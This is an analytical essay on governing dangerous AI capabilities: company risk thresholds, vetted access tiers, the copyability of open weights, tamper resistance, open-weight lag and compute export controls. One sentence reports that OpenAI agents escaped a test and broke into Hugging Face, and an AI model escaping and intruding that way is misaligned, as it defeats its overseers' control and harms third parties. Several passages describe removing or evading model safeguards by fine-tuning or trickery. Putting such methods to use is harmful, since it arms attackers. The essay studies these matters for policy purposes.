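AI companies describe dangerous abilities and then judge whether a model has them, because they have no measure like the ratio used to rank radioactive sources.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

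In August OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking abilities, and in September it rated the model Critical. It then released Astra to the public with refusals blocking those abilities. The Critical threshold therefore determined which uses needed vetting, while all other uses stayed in the open tier.

Anthropic has two formal thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known kind of weapon, and the second if it could help make new weapons capable of much greater damage. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview based on a separate judgement about hacking, and said its scaling policy did not require it to do so.

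It is especially hard to tell when a model has crossed a biological threshold, because a model that answers questions well may not help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models give novices that help. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet.

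The primary measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2 percent in the AI group and 6.6 percent in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

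This trial is better evidence than a written exam, and it suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It cannot rule out a meaningful benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also provides little evidence about experienced scientists or the much stronger models of late 2026. No comparable trial of the newer models seems to have appeared yet.

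Anthropic tightened its biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI tightened its own for ChatGPT agent that July, both before these results existed. Each company called the move a precaution and acknowledged that it had not established that its model crossed the threshold. That was reasonable, because an attack could happen before the companies had proof. But such precautions can keep useful tools from researchers for years unless companies repeat the tests and are willing to lower a rating.

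### Designs from outside the companies

The idea of graded access came from outside the AI companies. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access*, published in 2022, proposed that developers keep control of their models and let people use them only through a restricted interface, to allow safe uses to spread while preventing dangerous ones.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, developed a version for cybersecurity in *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025. It calls the idea differential access, and its aim is to give defenders a lead over attackers. Developers would choose between three approaches:

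- **Promote access.** Developers make lower-risk capabilities widely available and encourage defenders to use them.
- **Manage access.** Users get different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need.
- **Deny by default.** Only selected defenders can use the most dangerous capabilities.

The choice of approach depends partly on the model's abilities and partly on the defender's role and maturity. A hospital without security staff might benefit more from a finished product than from a model that writes exploits. IAPS wants defenders to have priority even under the strictest approach, so the design is not a simple ban.

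IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a differential access programme for a few major technology companies. In April, Glasswing was close to denial by default. OpenAI was already closer to managed access, and Axios contrasted OpenAI's wider release with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos at the time. Anthropic's October tiers have since brought the two companies' approaches closer together.

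A head start for defenders is useful only if they fix the flaws they find, because an unfixed flaw stays open to any attacker who finds it independently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of the organisations reported how many flaws they had fixed.

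### Small firms and foreigners

Big companies got the strongest tools first. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that giving defenders a head start is useful but objects that it mainly protects firms that can afford the contracts. Those firms depend on open-source software, whose maintainers often have no security budget and may be flooded with reports of flaws found by other people's AI.

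Both companies have tried to reduce this problem. Maintainers can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue as individuals, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Glasswing. But independent researchers, however skilled, still cannot apply for either company's offensive tier. Cost is another barrier. Justicz said he spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits.

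An October version of the instructions for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed an organisation's legal environment among the reasons for refusal, which is a further obstacle for foreign users. Anthropic considers whether someone might divert the capability or a government might force the organisation to hand it over. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

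Sometimes the government, rather than the company, decides who has access. In mid-2026 US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic first restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. The controls also covered the public model, Fable 5, and DIGIT reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore worldwide access after the government lifted them. A hospital abroad could therefore lose a defensive tool because of a US government decision, even if nobody suspected the hospital of wrongdoing.

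Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it promised further expansion in the United States and overseas. That is better than an American-only programme, but defenders in most countries would still depend on access they do not control.

### What monitoring costs, and what it can miss

Security work produces unusually sensitive logs. A log might contain a bank's private code and a working method for breaking into the bank's systems. Storing the logs reduces one risk but creates another, because anyone who stole them would have a list of targets.

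Without records, a company would find it much harder to notice that an approved customer had started attacking strangers. Anthropic plans a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control while its automated monitoring continues. Some organisations already have exemptions from data retention. Individuals have less power to negotiate and seem less likely to get such terms, so they may give up more privacy.

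Vetting also fails if people can reach the model without being vetted. In April Bloomberg reported that a small unauthorised group had used Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems, after guessing where to find the model online. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

The incident was more like Ravachol's theft of dynamite from a quarry than a false application. It showed that every contractor with access adds another place to guard, but it did not show that the approved partners were untrustworthy. Anthropic could at least shut off that route once it knew, because the model remained on servers, whereas thieves who copied the weights could keep using the model without them.

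### Company discretion and public licences

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Their commercial interests can conflict with that role. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, and also decides whether other security firms may use Mythos and build products on it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused a competitor for commercial reasons, but a rejected firm would find that hard to rule out.

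A company also has advantages as a gatekeeper. It knows what its models can do, can change the rules quickly when it releases a new one, and aims to answer a simple application in two days, whereas approval under the US select agent rules can take years. Someone who is refused a gun licence usually has only one authority to ask, but a defender whom one company rejects can apply to the other, as can a dishonest applicant.

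The main thing missing is an independent appeal. In its earlier single-level programme, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic provided an appeal form and admitted that it would sometimes reject eligible people by mistake. Under its current instructions, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

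EU officials who license explosives precursors must apply criteria set out in law, and applicants can appeal against a refusal. The select agent programme's record suggests that appeals may rarely succeed, but the possibility of review gives officials a reason to decide carefully, and a court can correct a rule that treats a whole group unfairly.

US officials help review applicants for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's instructions do not explain how much weight the officials' opinion carries or how an applicant could challenge it. Applicants could therefore face the delays of public licensing without its right of appeal.

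Companies could keep making the first decision quickly, give written reasons for a refusal, and let an outside panel review disputed cases. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, though it would need to see enough confidential evidence to overrule the company.

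## Why do copyable model weights break the comparison?

Anthropic could shut out the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview, but it could not have done so if it had published the model's weights. A developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model or to withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute.

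The table compares a weights file with three physical hazards that governments already regulate.

| | Fertilizer | Radioactive source | Pathogen sample | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use deplete it? | Yes | No, but it decays | No, it can regrow | No |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, with skill and time | Yes, perfectly and almost for free |
| Does a new user need a supplier? | Yes | Yes | Often, though many pathogens occur in nature | Only someone who has a copy |
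| Can officials trace it? | Partly, from sales records | Usually, from registers and radiation detectors | Partly, but a tiny theft may leave no gap in the stock | Not on private machines |
| Can the supplier recall it? | Only what buyers have not used | Yes, if the holder still has it | Not with certainty | No |
| Can the maker remove the dangerous part? | Partly, by diluting it | No, the radiation does the useful work | Sometimes, by weakening the strain | Not reliably |

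The biggest difference between model weights and hazardous materials is that weights are easy to copy. A bomber who wants another tonne of fertilizer has to go back to a seller, who may become suspicious. Anyone with a weights file can supply everyone else, including people the developer would have refused. Pathogens are the hazardous material most like weights, though they are much harder to copy.

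Restrictions on physical goods also become more effective as people use up their existing supplies. Pesticide suicides in South Korea fell over about three years as farmers used up their paraquat, but running a model doesn't use up its weights. An old model can still become less dangerous if people fix the software flaws it can be used to exploit. That doesn't help with biological weapons, because people can't remove the human body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software.

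Model weights are large files, but they are easy to carry. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to TechInformed, a technology news site. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive.

### One leak among a hundred

A developer could try to imitate the select agent rules by giving the weights only to approved organisations. Suppose 100 organisations each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year:

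Chance of no leak = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose the same organisations share a tonne of fertilizer equally, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing its 10 kg. The chance of at least one loss is still 63 percent. But whereas one leak of weights can supply everyone, the expected loss of fertilizer is only 10 kg, or 1 percent of the stock, and the chance of losing 50 kg or more is about 0.3 percent.

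Adding more holders therefore has very different effects on the two.

| Approved holders | Expected loss from a physical stock | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 230, as in the select agent programme | 1% | 90% |

If 100 holders each have a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, each would have to cut that chance to about 0.05 percent to bring the overall chance of a leak down to 5 percent.

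The 1 percent figure is invented, and real leaks would not be independent. If many holders used the same faulty software, their leaks would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one leak would be lower than 63 percent. If some holders were more careful than others but the average risk stayed the same, the chance would be slightly higher. Either way, a developer that shares weights with many organisations should plan for a leak.

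Pathogens are more like weights than fertilizer in this calculation, which is a good reason to let only two laboratories keep smallpox.

### Why a trained refusal isn't a licence

Developers often fine-tune open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, and to the user these refusals can look much like those of a hosted model. But someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model further so that it stops refusing, whereas someone who is refused a gun licence cannot rewrite the decision.

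*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, notes that many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can remove them and post the altered model for everyone else. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from the previous November, reported that people had already fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

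Sometimes a model has few effective safeguards to remove. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Researchers are looking for tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones that survive fine-tuning. Some have tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that this has tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user may be able to supply it in a prompt.

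Leaving hazardous material out of the training data, the nearest equivalent to selling diluted fertilizer, seems more promising because the model never learns the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported that this filtering made open-weight models resistant to tampering. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) easily reproduced the same apparent resistance in an unfiltered model by expressing its internal numbers in a different form. If that result holds up, filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. The finding is recent and other researchers may dispute it, but a developer who releases a model before the dispute is settled cannot take it back.

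*Beyond the Binary* points out that users can still trick even heavily protected closed models into answering requests they are meant to refuse. But the operator of a hosted model can then correct the weakness for everyone.

### Useful and dangerous abilities in one file

Someone who downloads a capable model to summarise contracts may also get its ability to find software flaws. The developer has to choose one access tier for the whole file, although most of what the file can do belongs in the free-sale tier.

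Filtering might separate some of these abilities. A model can be a good translator without knowing much about dangerous viruses, although a vaccine researcher would miss that knowledge. Separating them is much harder in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same skills.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They say that recent models from these companies are worse at cyberattacks but better at cyber defense. That would be an excellent result if it lasts, but nobody seems to have shown publicly how well the reductions survive fine-tuning.

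A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep its strongest one on its own servers. Each model is then a separate tier, much as a shop sells weak peroxide while the strong kind goes only to professionals. This works as long as the weaker model is good enough for most people. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of the latest version of its flagship Qwen model.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

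Keeping a model closed only delays wide access to its abilities, because other developers eventually publish the weights of models that are just as good. Researchers measure this delay, called the open-weight lag, by matching an open-weight model to an older closed model with a similar score and counting the months between their releases.

For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February:

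16 June − 5 February = 131 days ≈ 4.3 months

On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025. That makes the lag 204 days, or about 6.7 months. The same model's lag can therefore vary with the test.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of around three months.

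The lag in hacking ability may be longer. AISI puts it at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives that figure for the newer GLM-5.3. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and only four in hacking.

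These estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on similar questions. AISI's tests may understate what open models can do, because its researchers did not try every way of improving the models' performance.

An average lag can also hide a sudden jump. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent at developing attacks on a browser component, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which gives an attacker full control over what the target runs, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

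The closed models have since moved further ahead. AISI built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

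OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. These dates only extend the past lag forward, and AISI warned in mid-2026 that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open developers would repeat the latest jumps.

The lag could also grow if developers choose to wait before publishing weights. The Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek said in December it might stop publishing the weights of models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, unless its own analysis showed a margin of safety. If one developer holds back, it has little effect when a rival publishes a similar model, but only a few companies can make models this capable.

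### What defenders can do with a few months

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. GLM-5.2, which performed about as well on AISI's short tasks, came out about four months after Opus 4.6. By then, attackers could not use those 22 flaws against anyone who had installed the update.

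Firefox is close to the best case because it has a professional security team and can update most copies automatically. A hospital may have equipment that nobody has updated for years.

A fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out attacks from Firefox fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders therefore need to spend some of the extra months delivering fixes faster, as well as finding more flaws.

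Developers of open models can give others a little time to fix flaws by delaying the release of the weights. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ding and Anderson add that the company warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks is enough to fix an urgent problem in software that updates itself.

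Laws usually take longer than a few months, as the last revision of the EU's precursor rules did. A few extra months would also make little difference to a vaccine programme if, as Amodei fears, biological defences take years to put in place. So delaying open release is worth more in cybersecurity than in biology, unless those who gain the time already have a biological defence nearly ready.

### Costly hardware and missing skills

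Few people own a computer that can run the largest open models. Llama 3.1 405B needed roughly $200,000 worth of processors, and Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters, so most hobbyists and petty criminals could not afford the hardware to run it.

But people can rent the hardware instead of buying it. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models they were closest to. Buying the hardware also gets cheaper as smaller models improve. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year or less. The hardware barrier is therefore real but temporary, and a well-funded group may not face it at all.

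Someone who wants to hurt people also needs more than a model. In biology, they still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, as they would with a published genome. The trial of mid-2025 models supports this, since it found no significant benefit for novices on the main laboratory measure. But a model that can answer questions and diagnose mistakes might supply some of the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

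Cyberattacks need almost no materials, so the file is closer to a finished tool, as it was with encryption. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but the testers had given it a way in and the network had no active defenders. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal who can attack Firefox users through a malicious website still has to get people to visit it.

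These extra steps make any one person less likely to succeed. But more people can try, and a one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an automated attack.

### Added risk

Defenders of open models often argue that critics should count only the risk a new model adds:

Added risk = risk after the release − risk from everything already available

The right way to judge a release is to compare the help the new model gives with the help already available. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or an older open model, blocking the new one protects nobody. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that open models are useful to criminals, but not how many of the attacks would have happened without them.

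Every release changes what is already available, and so changes the baseline against which the next model is judged. Suppose the chance of a very serious attack is 2 percent a year, and a new open model raises it to 2.1 percent. A regulator might reasonably accept that increase. After ten such releases, the chance is 3 percent, 50 percent higher than at the start, although no single model added much. A regulator should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the models available two years earlier.

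Added risk is hard to measure even after a release. In early October 2026 Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3 was released. Later that month, there was a wave of serious security disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

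The test he proposed may not have been fair. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. If so, GLM-5.3's first weeks could not show what would have happened with Mythos. Black October doesn't settle the matter either, because companies also disclose flaws that their own staff found with AI, and many of those disclosures lead to fixes.

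### Could restriction make things less safe?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that it could, unless governments also offer people a supervised alternative. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the fact that only 39 countries host large public cloud-computing sites, and only 30 of those have the specialised processors that AI requires. A public hospital elsewhere can run a small downloaded model on an ordinary server or send patients' data to a foreign company.

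If governments restrict downloads, Gomes expects some users to turn to unapproved copies or suppliers outside Western rules, and others to become more dependent on foreign companies. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall by much.

There is good evidence that people get around restrictions. Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of controlled AI chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned.

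But neither example shows that restricting open models increases harm. The first is about chips, and the second is about workers ignoring office rules, perhaps often by using closed services such as ChatGPT. The effect of a restriction also depends on what people use instead. Someone who cannot download the most dangerous model may use an older, less capable one, just as a terrorist who cannot make a bomb may use a knife. Officials might know less about that person, but the public could still be safer.

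Gomes also objects that some operators let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can remove the models' safeguards. He is right, and operators should take this risk seriously. But an operator can inspect the training material, test the altered model and close the account, so restricting weights is more effective than he suggests.

The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and says only that displacement may cancel some of the benefit. That is compatible with restricting a few of the most capable models and leaving the rest open. He would put much of the control into AI chips instead, which is one way to limit harm once weights are public.

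Defenders may have a stronger complaint, which is that they cannot get capable closed models when they are attacked. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes Philip Rathle, an executive at another company, as saying that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to capable enough closed ones. His account is second-hand, but the problem is plausible. Even a two-day check is too slow for a company already under attack, so vetted access would have to be arranged in advance.

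Restriction also raises ordinary users' costs and limits their choice. Cybernews reports that Revolut, a European financial company, says it cut its coding costs by 90 percent by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that government limits on open models threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. That is a reasonable objection to restricting open models in general, but a much weaker one to holding back a single model that could help someone cause mass harm, since people could still download many others.

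### Where the comparison still works

Fertilizer controls are a reasonable guide to hosted access, where the operator can still refuse the next request, but a poor one for published weights. Pathogen controls are a better guide to weights. The select agent programme approves an organisation before it receives a sample, since a later check might come too late. A developer would likewise have to test a model before publishing it, and the tests would need to cover what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

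An AI model could also move to a less restricted tier as it ages, which would make little sense for fertilizer. A developer could offer a new model only through its own servers, give defenders several months to fix the flaws it finds, and then publish the weights. Models with the hacking ability of the February 2026 frontier were free to download by June, so a planned release might not make ordinary users wait much longer than they already do. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to wait until a defence existed, which might mean never publishing the weights.

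## What can still be controlled once model weights are public?

A developer cannot control a model's weights after publishing them, but many people who want to misuse the model still need something from a company. They may have to rent processors, buy chemicals or order DNA, and the supplier can refuse. A supplier can stop only the people who depend on it, so the developer's decisions before release matter most.

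### Testing the model an attacker would have

In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 because of safety concerns. Before releasing it that August as gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a copy to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking. The copy still fell short of the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and it was at most slightly better at biology than open models already available.

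OpenAI's test is the right kind for open weights, because someone will eventually remove the model's refusals. But it can underestimate the danger, since outsiders will have years to improve on OpenAI's methods. A cautious developer would therefore publish only models that score well below the threshold.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* describes research in which people did this while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

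The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including open ones. Elsewhere such testing is mostly voluntary. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used software to flag documents containing terms associated with biological threats, then had a second model judge which of them to remove.

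Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data with hazardous material filtered out. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

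However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Filtering therefore does less to stop someone who already has the right scientific papers than someone who relies on what the model learned in training. Kimi K3 is also about 400 times larger than these models, and a model that size might infer some of what was left out of its training data. Later work also found that an unfiltered model can show the same apparent resistance. Filtering is therefore a useful extra precaution, but a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

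### Four kinds of release

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. It describes four kinds of access, without numbered tiers or fixed thresholds.

| Access | Which models | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may download the weights | Most models | The model is low-risk under a credible standard |
| Approved researchers may download them | Models above a safety threshold that would clearly benefit science | The researcher is qualified and can store the weights securely |
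| Researchers may use the model but not take the weights | Riskier models that are still useful for research | The work can be done inside a controlled system, or "sandbox" |
| No release | Models that nobody can release safely | Nothing, since this is the default when evidence of safety is missing |

Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. One suggested format for the evidence is a safety case, which combines a precise claim about a model, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. The claim might be that the model gives no significant help with making a nerve agent, even after fine-tuning.

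The paper does not name a body that could overrule a developer. It expresses hope for formal international standards eventually, but until those exist, companies would mostly judge their own models.

The second kind of access is the weakest part of the scheme. The paper compares it to UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data, but Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers never receive a copy of the weights.

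The scheme also depends on less careful developers joining it, because a strict company can't keep an ability scarce if another company publishes a model that has it. In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might be useful for weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. *Beyond the Binary* treats the two models as functionally similar. That goes too far, because a general score doesn't show how much either model would help with a weapon.

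### Who can refuse after release

| Who could refuse | Whom this might stop | Who would get through |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that host weights | Casual users who want an easy download | Anyone who finds a copy elsewhere |
| Companies that run open models for customers | People without suitable hardware | People with hardware, or with a less careful host |
| Companies that rent out processors | Large customers, if the company checks who they are | Small customers and those with a convincing front |
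| Chip makers and exporters | Groups that need many new chips | Smugglers and people who already have enough chips |
| Chemical and DNA suppliers | Attackers who need materials | Hackers, and buyers with a plausible business |

Hugging Face, the largest site for open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. It could remove a dangerous one, but users can still share the file directly with each other, as they did with LLaMA. Licence terms offer even less control. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers reportedly adapted a Llama model for military purposes.

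Companies that run open models for others have more control. Many people never download the weights and instead send requests to one of these companies. OpenRouter, for example, passes users' requests to many models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models handled about 61 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2026. The companies running those models could monitor and refuse requests much as OpenAI does. A customer they turned away could still rent processors and run the same model unsupervised, unless the company renting them out also checked.

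### Checking who rents the processors

The United States introduced such a check in November 2026, but only for certain foreign customers. It had begun blocking sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and extended the restriction in 2023 to Chinese companies buying them in other countries. But these companies could apparently rent time on the same chips legally in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the new rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the restrictions.

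The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A company generally needs a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a business headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

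National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the customer checks work. BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre identifies its customers and their owners. If the centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts renting them to a restricted customer.

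The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far more than anyone needs to run an open model. At one byte for each parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 trillion bytes, and an H100 holds 80 billion:

Chips needed to hold Kimi K3 = 2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

A customer could therefore run the model with about 5 percent of the computing power that triggers the rule, though in practice it would need some spare memory.

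Training a model is different. The largest Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them perform 3 × 10¹⁷:

Training time = 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 67 million seconds ≈ 2.1 years

The rule could therefore slow a Chinese company that wants to train a new leading model, and so delay the next open release. It does almost nothing to stop people from misusing a model that is already public. For example, it doesn't apply to an American criminal who rents 35 chips in Ohio.

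Lowering the threshold enough to catch that person would mean checking thousands of universities and small companies, most of them harmless. A basic identity check for every customer might be worth the trouble because it would help investigators later, like the register of fertilizer sales in Oklahoma. But the check would not show the cloud company what the customer was doing with the processors.

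The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It now says that its 2023 rule already covered the practice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new authority. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

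### Chemicals and DNA

Supplier checks don't depend on where an attacker got the instructions. A shop that reports an odd purchase of peroxide, or a DNA company that screens an order for part of a dangerous virus, can catch someone who used an open model just as it can someone who used a printed manual. These checks still work when people remove a model's refusals.

Controls on physical materials don't help against cyberattacks, and they already have gaps. For example, the United States has no federal check on fertilizer buyers, and the DNA policy exempts privately funded laboratories. A capable model might also help an attacker find those gaps, for example by suggesting an ingredient that sellers don't watch.

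If open models lead more people to attempt attacks, suppliers would have to improve just to keep the number of attacks steady:

Attacks = N × (1 − r)

If suppliers stop 50 percent of 10 serious attempts, five attacks go ahead. If attempts double to 20, suppliers have to stop 75 percent to keep the total at five. These numbers are invented, but they show why a backstop that is good enough today may not be good enough after a model's weights are released.

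*Beyond the Binary* recommends tighter oversight of laboratory equipment and precursor materials for this reason. Governments would have good reason to do this even if no developer published another model, because people can also get dangerous advice from books, colleagues and closed models.

### American law on the weights themselves

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it formally rescinded in November 2026.

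American officials have used export law more forcefully against hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone, including users the rule did not cover (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

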